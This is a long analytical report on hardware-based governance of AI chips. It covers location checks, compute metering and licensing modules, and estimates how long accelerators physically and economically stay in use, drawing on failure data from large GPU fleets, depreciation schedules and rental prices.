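# How long AI accelerators stay in use, and how soon governed chips could supply most frontier training compute

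## What counts as a governed chip, a chip's life and frontier compute

Some proposals would govern artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. Manufacturers would build features into new AI chips that let a government or an auditor confirm where a chip is, measure how much computation it performs, or stop it from running without permission. Such a rule would apply only to chips made after it takes effect, and the millions already in data centers would keep working without the features. The rule's reach therefore depends on how quickly new chips supply more computing power than old ones and, for the most powerful models, on which chips their developers use for training.

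An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center chip specialised for AI computation, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Developers need accelerators to train a model, which can occupy many thousands of chips on one calculation for months, and then to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that chips are a promising point of control because anyone can copy data and algorithms but not hardware, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain.

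### What the features would do

Verifying location is the simplest of them. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, provided that the reply comes from that chip. The chip therefore needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy out. Owners could use this check to show that they still hold the chips they bought under export controls.

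A meter would count the operations a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators can rely only on the developers' own figures. One design in Ansari's survey scatters 10,000 tiny security blocks across a chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. On an H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2023 and 2024, the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of the area. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development.

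The licence is the strongest feature, and *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how one could work. Every high-performance data-center chip would contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's basic software is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require one, that the chip holds a current operating licence. This licence is a key made for that one chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. A smuggled chip that needs a licence would therefore work only until the licence expired.

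### New silicon or a firmware update

Some of these features don't need a new chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", compare four ways of adding them. Designers can build them into the chip or its circuit board, which gives the best security but takes years of preparation and cannot be applied to existing chips. A retrofit can add a separate component, for instance by replacing the controller that connects an accelerator to the network. The manufacturer can also change the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device, or supply software for the ordinary processors that manage the accelerators.

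Many chips accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, so Nvidia could in principle issue a version for existing accelerators that needs occasional authorisation to keep running. This is less secure against an owner who wants to evade it. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone with physical access to the chip disturbs its voltage at the moment of the signature check so that the chip accepts other firmware. An owner might also never install the update. Software offers even less control. It can produce a signed record of what ran on a chip, but it cannot stop the owner from running something else.

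The measures closest to actual use in late 2026 are nearly all software or firmware. In 2025 The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described an optional software update that relies on security functions already present in Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool now lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, the company announced on 30 November that cloud firms outside the US that rent out its GPUs will have to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. *Methodology*, by the computing research institute Epoch AI, cites Nvidia's own count of about 7 million GPUs of its two main recent generations shipped outside China by October 2025, and 100,000 is about 1.4 percent of that total.

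The main bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, takes a similar approach. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would require exported accelerators to have a "chip security mechanism", but a software location check would satisfy this requirement, and periodic audits of the site might too. Under one clause, the section cannot be read as an order to mandate a kill switch, or location checks that require physical changes to hardware. Another clause exempts chips in the United States. In mid-November, Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) described the act as still under negotiation within the annual defence bill. Everyone could comply with a version containing these clauses without any chip being governed in the sense that matters for turnover.

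Here, a governed chip is an accelerator shipped with working hardware features that let an outside party verify or limit its location or use. Any accelerator without such features is ungoverned, including an H100 that reports its position through Fleet Intelligence. A chip with CNAS's security module would count as governed from the day it ships, even if no regulator had yet switched on the licence requirement, because the hardware needed to enforce it would already be in place. The forecast in later sections covers governed chips in this sense, which require new silicon. A firmware update can reach old chips as well as new ones, so its spread has little to do with how long chips last.

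Software updates are probably enough for some purposes, so not every use has to wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne think that software verification on existing chips may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. They do not expect it to hold against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. The wait for new chips therefore matters most for agreements between rival states and for chips whose owners nobody can inspect.

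### Four lives of one H100

People who argue about how long AI chips last often mean different things by "last". For example, a cloud company might buy an H100 for about $30,000 in early 2023, a few months after Nvidia began shipping the design. Epoch AI estimates that the average price that year was $27,000 to $35,000.

A chip's physical life is the time until it fails permanently. This depends on things like heat and workload, and engineers can measure it, at least across a large fleet.

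Its accounting life is the number of years over which the company spreads the cost of the chip in its accounts. If the company chooses five years, it books $6,000 a year, and in early 2026 the chip stands in the accounts at $12,000. If it chooses six, the annual cost falls to $5,000 and the same chip on the same day stands at $15,000. Nothing about the hardware has changed. (Both schedules are illustrations, not any company's actual policy.)

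The chip's economic life is the time for which running it earns its owner more than retiring or replacing it. If the H100 still earns more in rent than it costs in electricity and upkeep, a company with spare power and floor space should keep it running. If power is limited, a newer, more efficient chip could earn more from the same supply, so replacing the H100 may be more profitable even if it works perfectly. Economic life therefore changes with the market and can differ between owners of identical chips. If the company sells the H100 to someone with cheaper electricity, the chip's economic life ends for the first owner, but it still works as well as before and is still ungoverned.

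The frontier lifespan differs from the others because it is measured for a chip design, not for each chip. It runs from the design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For every H100, it began in late 2022. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia was still selling chips of the H100's generation in late 2025, so an H100 from those last batches was already three years into its frontier lifespan when it was first used. The end of the period can be identified only in hindsight, because another frontier model trained on the old chips would extend it. It also falls somewhat later than the last day of training, because developers publish a model after they finish it. After the frontier lifespan ends, an H100 can still be used for years for inference or smaller models.

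These four periods can end in almost any order, and a figure for one is poor evidence about another. Epoch AI estimates that the typical lifespan of Nvidia's data-center chips is probably three to six years. That range is precise enough for Epoch's purpose of deciding how far back to count sales, but it does not show when developers stop training frontier models on a design. The relevant measure for estimating how much ungoverned compute remains in the world is the retirement rate, which is the fraction of existing computing power that fails or is scrapped each year, not counting chips that are merely resold.

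### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Chips differ too much in power for a plain count to mean anything, so analysts convert them to a common unit. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100. For a batch of identical chips:

computing power in H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ the same figure for one H100)

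"Dense" excludes the higher figure that manufacturers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated deliveries, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major labs widely use them for both inference and training. The choice usually makes little difference to the comparison, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long.

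Epoch AI itself calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. No real training run keeps its chips at their peak, often because of limits in memory or networking, which H100e leaves out. The H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and IFP, another think tank, describes it as essentially a memory-heavy H100, yet each chip counts as one H100e. Links between chips also matter, especially for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data. A thousand H100e in one well-connected cluster can therefore train a model that would be hard to train on a thousand H100e scattered across small servers.

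H100e can undervalue or overvalue new chips relative to old ones. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the successors to the H100's generation, can compute with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, so H100e undervalues them for any work that developers manage to do in that format. But Epoch AI finds that the memory bandwidth of non-Chinese chips (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory) grew by only about 13 percent a year from 2017 to 2025, so a chip with twice the H100e rating may not be twice as good at work limited by memory bandwidth. H100e is still the most practical unit available, and it is accurate enough to distinguish a tenth of the world's compute from half, but not to support fine distinctions.

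### A majority of what?

The compute stock is the total computing power, in H100e, of all accelerators in existence and still usable. Compute additions are the computing power of accelerators newly delivered in a period. A rule on new chips acts on the additions, and the stock changes only as they accumulate:

stock next year = stock this year × (1 − retirement rate) + additions during the year

Coverage is the share of added compute that comes from governed chips. In a hypothetical world with a stock of 100 units and no retirements, suppose a rule's first year adds another 100 units at 80 percent coverage. At the end of that year, governed chips make up 80 of the 200 units, or 40 percent of the stock. The crossover is the date when governed chips first make up more than half of a stated quantity of compute. In this example, the crossover comes immediately for additions but has not yet come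 for the stock. If coverage stayed below half permanently and both kinds of chip lasted equally long, the stock would never cross over.

Published totals only approximate the stock as defined here. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. That figure counts all chips delivered, including those not yet installed and those since scrapped. Epoch AI expects retirements to have only a small effect, because deliveries have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the total. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the underlying estimates mostly span a factor of about two.

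A crossover in the whole stock may be the wrong thing to ask about for AI governance, because most accelerators have nothing to do with training the most powerful models. O'Gara and colleagues write that only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and that training such a system typically takes more than 100,000 H100s. Clusters have grown since, but 100,000 H100e is less than 1 percent of that 15 million. Governed chips could therefore make up most of the world's compute while every frontier model was trained on ungoverned ones, or the reverse.

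The governed share of the compute that frontier developers own or rent is a closer measure, but it can still differ from the governed share of frontier training compute, because those developers also serve customers and run many experiments. Suppose a developer has 60 units of old ungoverned chips and 40 units of new governed ones. If it serves customers on the old chips and trains its next large model on the new ones, governed chips supply all of its frontier training, though they are a minority of what it holds. If a long training run is already under way on the old chips when the new ones arrive, and the new ones are used to serve customers, governed chips supply none of its frontier training.

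The third quantity is the compute spent on frontier training runs, meaning the training of the models that use the most compute at their time, here the ten largest unless another definition is given. It measures work done over a period, the number of chips multiplied by the time they spend on the runs, whereas the other two quantities count hardware on a given day. Because it covers only ten models, it also changes in jumps. If the largest run uses more compute than the other nine together, and uses only governed or only ungoverned chips, then its developer's choice of cluster determines whether governed chips supply more than half of the total.

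## How often accelerators fail and how long they physically last

A large training cluster can have frequent failures even if each chip fails only once in several years. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training cluster with 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is about 17,500 failures a year, or one per chip roughly every six years, and many of them do the chip no lasting harm. The retirement rate depends only on the chips that never return to work, and most studies don't count those separately.

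### What studies count as a failure

Engineers count interruptions because they delay training. Thousands of chips work together so closely that one bad GPU or cable can stop the whole job. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition of failure as any departure from correct service. A crash therefore counts as a failure even if every chip works normally a minute later.

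A transient error, such as a flipped bit in memory, can crash a program but leave the chip ready to restart at once. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such crashes, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Other faults need a technician to reset the chip, reboot the server or make a repair before the chip can be used again. Only permanent failures, which no reset or repair can fix, shrink the compute stock, because the owner scraps the chip. The "fatal failures" in *Leto* are a broader group that covers every fault needing a reset, a repair or a replacement.

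Counts of machines taken out of service can also overstate permanent hardware failures. Operators remove servers with confirmed defects, but also servers that run slowly or that they merely distrust, so *From Detection to Recovery* warns against treating removals as hardware defects. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, with many failures requiring vendor repair. If every failure were permanent, these rates would add up to 24 to 60 percent a year. But vendors repair machines so they can return to service, and if IBM's percentage refers to servers with several GPUs each, the rate per chip is lower still.

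### Meta's H100s

The most quoted figures for modern chips come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024. As Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reports for the website Tom's Hardware, Meta used 16,384 H100s and logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. GPU faults, including faults in the links between GPUs, caused 148 of them, and the GPUs' memory caused another 72. The conversion to a yearly rate is short:

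220 faults ÷ 16,384 chips = 1.34 percent in 54 days

1.34 percent × (365 ÷ 54) = about 9 percent a year

This is an upper bound on the permanent losses during the run, because one chip can fail twice, a link fault may lie in a connector, and many chips return to service after a reset. The bound applies only to fairly new chips. Shilov multiplies the rate by three to get 27 percent over three years, but adds that GPUs probably fail more often after their first year, which 54 days of data cannot confirm or rule out.

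Meta later reported the causes of interruptions to a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. GPU memory accounted for 155 and faulty GPU computation for 50. These counts show the mix of faults but not their yearly rate. Faulty computation used to be the leading cause and is now fourth, which Meta credits to fixing particular failure modes and aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Interruptions can therefore become less frequent even if the chips are no more durable, because operators get better at keeping bad chips out of important jobs.

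### The Delta cluster

Data from Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, come closer to a count of dead chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s (the design before the H100) and 400 of the related but less powerful A40s over 855 days from January 2022. It reports 63,253 errors on the 848 GPUs, about 75 per chip. More than 38,000 were memory errors of one type, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of those.

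Far fewer chips had the faults that lead to replacement. Six had double-bit errors, in which two bits flip together and error correction cannot restore them. On four, the chip failed to swap a damaged row of memory for a spare. Most of these errors came during the testing phase, and the authors think that staff "likely replaced" the affected GPUs. Losing six of 848 chips over 855 days is a rate of 0.3 percent a year.

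That figure is probably too low, because it covers only memory. A broader count would add the four GPUs whose memory errors spread beyond the affected program and the 31 times a server lost contact with a GPU. If every case involved a different GPU and staff scrapped them all, Delta would have lost 45 GPUs, or about 2.3 percent a year. This count still excludes faults in the links between GPUs and in a small helper processor on each GPU, which staff normally cleared by resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

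A later version of the paper, by Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), adds 608 H100s. The study's "2.5 years" of data applies to the A100s, which it covers for 895 days. The H100 data covers only 146 days, up to March 2025. The H100s had 24 memory errors that error correction could not fix, a per-chip rate 3.2 times that of the A100s. The authors suspect the H100's larger memory is the cause. Other parts of the H100s did better, with no link errors and only three failures of the helper processor, which often caused trouble on the A100s.

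The 24 memory errors also show that chips can have errors much more often than they fail permanently. If each error had destroyed a different chip, about 10 percent of the chips would have been lost per year. But the H100's recovery mechanisms, such as switching to spare memory, handled 92 percent of the errors. Roughly two errors remain, equivalent to losing 0.8 percent of the chips per year, and a reset may have fixed those too.

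### Titan's bad resistor

The most thorough public record of a large GPU fleet comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran scientific calculations on 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs for nearly seven years, from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's operation.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the laboratory had expected one failure a day and at first saw about one a week. One failure a week among Titan's 18,688 GPUs is 0.3 percent a year. Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015. At the worst point, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a rate equivalent to 23 percent of its GPUs a year.

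The GPU chips themselves were sound. ORNL's summary of the research, under the same title, traces the failures to a resistor on the circuit board that was corroded by silver sulfide. The boards were hard to repair, so the laboratory replaced them whole, about 9,500 by July 2017. It used a predictive model from Nvidia, which took account of age, heat and position in the room, to choose which boards to replace. Many GPUs were removed before they failed, so the number of replacements overstates the number of failures.

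In a worked example about scheduling, Zimmer and colleagues assume one failure a day among the 9,500 newer GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 older ones. Those rates are about 4 percent and 20 percent a year, even though the GPUs have the same design and are in the same building. A later analysis, *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), also splits the records into an old and a new batch and finds many more failures in the old one.

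Titan's GPUs failed at a moderate rate over its whole life. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) reanalyses data on 19,319 of them, of which 1,127 failed by losing contact with their server and 3,093 through double-bit errors, or 22 percent in total. If all of them had run for the six years of full operation, the average rate would be about 4 percent a year. The actual rate was somewhat higher because many ran for less time.

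### Where GATE's 0.3 a year comes from

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that compute depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. The only basis its documentation gives is the failure rate of GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, calculated as one divided by the 2.8 years they lasted on average before failing. That calculation actually gives 0.36. The documentation also mentions that the GPUs installed in 2017 lasted longer.

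Dividing one by the average life doesn't give a reliable failure rate for Titan. The calculation works only if the failure rate is constant and the average covers complete lives, with every unit followed until it fails. Most of Titan's GPUs never failed while under observation. The laboratory removed thousands of them early, and their replacements had only a few years to run before the whole machine was shut down. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that the records cover more than 30,000 GPUs. The total of 100,000 GPU-years is therefore a little over three years per GPU, counting both those that failed and those that didn't. The average of 2.8 years probably reflects how long the GPUs were observed more than how long they could have lasted.

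At a rate of 0.3 failures per GPU per year, Titan would have lost about 15 GPUs every day for years. It actually lost 12 a day at the height of the crisis and one a week at the start.

Someone could still defend 0.3 as an allowance for obsolescence, but that would need evidence about markets, and GATE relies on evidence about breakage. There is also no reason to expect a corroded resistor from 2012 to predict the average life of an H100. The pattern might carry over, however, since a hidden defect appeared after about three good years and affected much of a fleet at once. A similar defect in a current design could retire a large part of the ungoverned stock early, but no one could rely on it happening.

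### How many chips would be left

If a constant fraction of chips fails each year, the share still working after *n* years is (1 − retirement rate)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Retirement rate | Basis | Left after 3 years | Left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | Close to the generous count for Delta | 94 percent | 89 percent |
| 9 percent | Llama 3 faults, all treated as permanent | 75 percent | 57 percent |
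| 30 percent | GATE's assumption | 34 percent | 12 percent |

(GATE runs in continuous time, where a rate of 0.3 leaves slightly more: 41 and 17 percent.)

A range of 1 to 5 percent a year seems most reasonable for physical failure alone. Delta's record supports the lower part of that range, and Titan's, including failures from its defect, supports the top. Nine percent is a good pessimistic case. None of these records supports 30 percent as a lasting rate. Owners also scrap working chips for economic reasons, which would add to these rates.

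The difference between an annual failure rate of 2 percent and one of 9 percent is modest over three years but large over ten. If the rate stays constant, 82 percent of the chips are left after ten years in the first case and 39 percent in the second. The rate may rise, however, because old hardware tends to wear out.

### The unnamed Google architect

One much-repeated claim, if true, would make wear the main limit on how long AI chips stay in use. It comes from an October 2024 post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor on X, quoting someone described as a principal generative-AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov, writing in Tom's Hardware, took the quotation to mean that a GPU in use 60 to 70 percent of the time typically survives for one to two years, and three at most, but said the publication could not verify who the person was. According to Network World's *Do data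 center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, a Google spokesperson called the remarks inaccurate and said the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards". Google gave no failure rate, so its denial is not much better evidence than the claim.

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the quotation to a screenshot that probably came from a paid interview. Investors pay insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for such interviews, and confident answers bring more work. In the wording Goedecke reproduces, the architect talks of constant high utilisation "for a year or two" and then guesses a lifespan of "three years at most". The "year or two" seems to describe the workload, but it was retold as a lifespan.

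The claim has gained authority because others have repeated it. Kshirsagar writes in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, published by a Princeton research centre, that technical analyses have "converged" on one to three years. The only evidence of physical failure in that piece is the same architect's statement, and the rest of the argument is about chips becoming obsolete. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* also repeats the figure and gives five years as the limit for GPUs under lighter use.

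The claim fits the failure data poorly. If H100s lasted two years on average and failed at a constant rate, about 1,200 of them would have failed during Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run. Meta logged 220 GPU and memory faults of every kind. Chips could still run well for two years and then fail together in the third, which only data from older fleets can test. Goedecke collects some evidence on older fleets. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired a server with A100s, a design from 2020. Both companies were describing their own equipment, and a server can stay in service while technicians replace the GPUs inside it. Titan's data are stronger evidence. In the coolest part of its cabinets, more than 95 percent of GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, the share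 was above 90 percent in the best positions there and above 60 percent in the worst.

### Heat, workload and spare parts

Heat is the best-documented cause of early failure. Titan's cabinets took in cold air at the bottom, so the GPUs at the top got air that the others had already warmed and failed sooner and more often. ORNL also found a strong correlation between failures and use, so the architect was probably right about the direction of the effect, if not its size.

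Current chips run hotter. According to Network World, the H100's generation draws more than 700 watts and Blackwell up to 1,000, and air can no longer cool them efficiently. Better cooling may offset the extra heat, but there is little evidence on how long these chips last, because Blackwell has been shipping in volume only since about the start of 2025 and no large fleet of it has run for three years.

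Steady work may damage a chip less than stopping and starting. Jon Peddie, who runs a market research firm for computer graphics, told Network World that switching a chip on and off damages it because the changes in temperature strain its connections. Cui and colleagues give the same explanation for some of the GPUs that lost contact with their servers. Delta's A100s had an average utilisation of 51 percent and its H100s 41 percent, less than the 60 to 70 percent reported for cloud companies. Delta's low losses may therefore make the chips look somewhat more durable than they are.

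A GPU's memory can deteriorate for a long time before the chip needs replacing. An A100-generation GPU can replace up to 512 damaged memory rows with spares, whereas earlier designs could only retire 64 pages (small blocks) of memory. Once the spares for a damaged area run out, the next repair fails, and Delta's staff replace GPUs whose repairs keep failing.

How long the whole server lasts then depends on the supply of spare parts. When Titan's GPUs began to fail, Nvidia had stopped making the K20X and had not forecast the need for so many replacements. The laboratory eventually got thousands of cards, some from existing supplies and some newly made, but never enough for the whole machine. Owners of ungoverned chips would face a similar shortage if a rule required governance features in all new production, because any more ungoverned spares would have to come from existing stock or broken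 servers. They could prepare by stockpiling spares. If 2 percent of chips failed each year, an owner would need about 1,200 spares to keep 10,000 chips running for six years. At 9 percent, the owner would need about 5,400.

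## When owners stop using working accelerators: depreciation, rental prices and resale

If 1 to 5 percent of chips fail permanently each year, at least two-thirds of the H100s sold in 2023 will still work in 2030. Whether anyone still runs them will depend on what they earn and what they cost to run. Investors have argued about this since 2025, mostly in terms of depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads a chip's cost over its accounting life. Depreciation figures are easy to find but poor evidence of when owners switch chips off. Rental prices and the dates when cloud companies withdrew older chips are better evidence.

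### Accounting lives in company filings

Between 2020 and 2024 the big cloud companies lengthened the accounting lives of their servers, mostly from three or four years to five or six. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) quotes the filings in which Amazon, Meta and Oracle announced their latest changes. Hudson Labs covers Microsoft's change in *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* and Meta's earlier change in *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. *Resetting GPU Depreciation*, a survey by the analyst firm theCUBE Research, provides the 2025 lives for Alphabet, CoreWeave and Nebius, as well as Amazon's older history. CoreWeave and Nebius are "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

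| Company | Accounting life of servers | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for the rest | 3 to 4 in January 2020; 4 to 5 in January 2022; 5 to 6 in early 2024; 6 to 5 for a subset in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 in July 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | 4 to 5; 5 to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | 4 to 5 in June 2022; 5 to 6 in June 2024 |
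| CoreWeave | 6 years | – |
| Nebius | 4 years | – |

Amazon attributed its 2024 increase in the useful life of its servers to "continuous improvements" in its hardware, software and data center designs. A year later it shortened the useful life of some servers and network equipment because technology was developing faster, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Meta and Oracle said only that they had assessed useful lives.

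Meta added six months to the assumed useful life of its equipment, which cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened its assumed life by a full year, but expected this to reduce operating income by only about $0.7 billion on the equipment it already held. Clapham finds this odd, since Amazon owns much more equipment than Meta. The gap would make sense if Amazon's change applied to only a small subset of its equipment.

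The only clear change in 2026 was to the useful lives of buildings. Microsoft (2026) announced on its July earnings call that it was extending those of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, based on its operating history and expected use. It did not change its range for servers. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which runs into 2026, lists no Amazon change after the 2025 cut.

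### Burry's argument and the replies

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in *The Big Short*, accused the cloud companies of overstating their profits. He thinks the real replacement cycle is two to three years, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), and estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. They would still book the whole cost eventually, so the dispute is about when it reduces their profits.

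Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last and stay in use. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia sells the chips and its customers' depreciation schedules are what Burry disputes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued instead in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

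*Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes Burry's earlier response to the claim that old chips are still busy: "Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable." Burry points out that airlines keep old planes for the Thanksgiving and Christmas rush, but the planes earn little and are worth little. Rajgopal partly agrees, saying that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off.

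That may be a good argument about profits, but the old planes are still flying. A barely profitable chip is as much a part of the ungoverned stock as a highly profitable one. Burry could be right about the full $176 billion even if no chips leave service early.

Chris Brightman, an investment manager, thinks the real lives of accelerators are much shorter than five or six years. According to Fortune (2026), he considers an asset obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, operating expenses and cost of capital. That is the right test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner deciding whether to switch one off should ignore the purchase cost, because switching it off won't recover that money.

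### Why accounting lives say little about retirement

Under accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to use it (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). CoreWeave and Nebius can therefore choose six and four years, respectively, for similar Nvidia chips without either being wrong. Most published useful-life figures also cover servers and network equipment in general, including many machines without AI chips.

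Two companies can report similar yearly depreciation even if one plans to keep its chips much longer, because companies depreciate only the part of the cost that they don't expect to recover through resale. Suppose one company buys a chip for $30,000 and plans to sell it for $12,000 after three years. It books $6,000 of depreciation a year. Another company buys an identical chip for the same price, plans to keep it for six years and expects to get nothing for it at the end, so it books $5,000 a year.

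When the depreciation schedule runs out, the company stops booking a cost for the chip and can keep using it for as long as it likes. It can also retire the chip before then and book the remaining cost at once. Cooper thinks this gives managers a reason to set realistic lives, since they would have to explain the loss to investors.

Amazon took such a loss in late 2024, when it decided to retire some servers and network equipment early. It booked about $920 million for that quarter and expected another $0.6 billion in 2025. This is better evidence than a revised schedule because it concerns equipment that Amazon planned to stop using. The loss is small beside the roughly $185 billion of equipment Amazon then owned. But that comparison understates the share of servers and network equipment retired, because the total includes trucks and robots and the charge covers only costs not yet booked.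 The retired machines probably weren't recent AI servers, since by its own account Amazon had not retired any servers with A100s as of early 2026.

### The retirement condition

An owner who wants to make money should keep a chip running as long as it earns more than the owner would save by switching it off:

rent per hour × share of hours rented > power + hosting + repair, per hour

Hosting covers floor space, cooling, network connections and staff. A company that uses its own chips, as Meta does, collects no rent, but it can substitute the price it would otherwise pay to rent the same computing power.

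An H100 draws about 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $0.11 an hour, or $980 a year. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a rental price of $2.74 an hour, based on an index of neocloud transactions. That is about 24 times the cost of the electricity.

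Besides electricity, owners pay for hosting and repairs. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, with $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation (space in someone else's data center). Zeoli uses the same total for an H100, which may be too low because data centers usually charge by the amount of power a customer reserves, and an H100 needs more. If hosting costs rise in proportion to power, hosting an H100 costs about $0.81 an hour. Repair costs are harder to estimate. One way is to assume that the owner replaces 2 percent of the chips each year (the likely failure rate) or 9 percent (the pessimistic one), at $30,000 each.

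| Cost per hour | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Hosting | $0.36 | $0.81 |
| Repair | $0.07 | $0.31 |
| Total | $0.54 | $1.23 |

If customers rent the chip for 70 percent of the hours in a year, as Zeoli assumes, it brings in an average of $1.92 an hour over the year. Keeping it on is worthwhile in both cases. The rent would have to fall from $2.74 an hour to $1.76 in the high case, or to $0.77 in the low one, before switching it off made sense.

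Hosting matters more here than the price of electricity, since doubling the electricity price would add only $0.11 an hour. Whether the owner can avoid the hosting cost depends partly on the lease. A company with three years left to pay on a hall saves no rent by switching off its chips, so it should keep them running even if they rent for very little. Once the lease ends, the company can avoid the whole hosting bill, and the chips may no longer be worth keeping. The credit-rating agency Moody's notes in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years but are getting shorter to match the life of the computing equipment, usually with options to renew. Owners may therefore retire chips in batches as leases end.

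### When power or floor space runs short

An owner may replace a chip that is still profitable if a better chip could take its place. Suppose a data center has no spare power, and its owner could swap H100s for B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rent at $9.52 an hour. A B200 takes about 2.0 kilowatts, assuming the same proportion of overheads as the H100.

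The comparison has to include the price of the new chip, because the owner hasn't spent that money yet. theCUBE Research describes current top GPUs as costing more than $50,000. Spread over four years, $50,000 comes to $1.43 an hour. Hosting drops out, because the owner pays for the full hall either way. Leaving out repairs and interest, each kilowatt then earns:

H100: ($2.74 × 0.7 − $0.11) ÷ 1.4 = $1.29 an hour

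B200: ($9.52 × 0.7 − $0.16 − $1.43) ÷ 2.0 = $2.54 an hour

The swap nearly doubles what the site earns from its power, even though every H100 it removes was making money. This result depends heavily on the B200's rent of $9.52, an implied price in a very tight market. If that rent fell below about $6, the swap would no longer pay.

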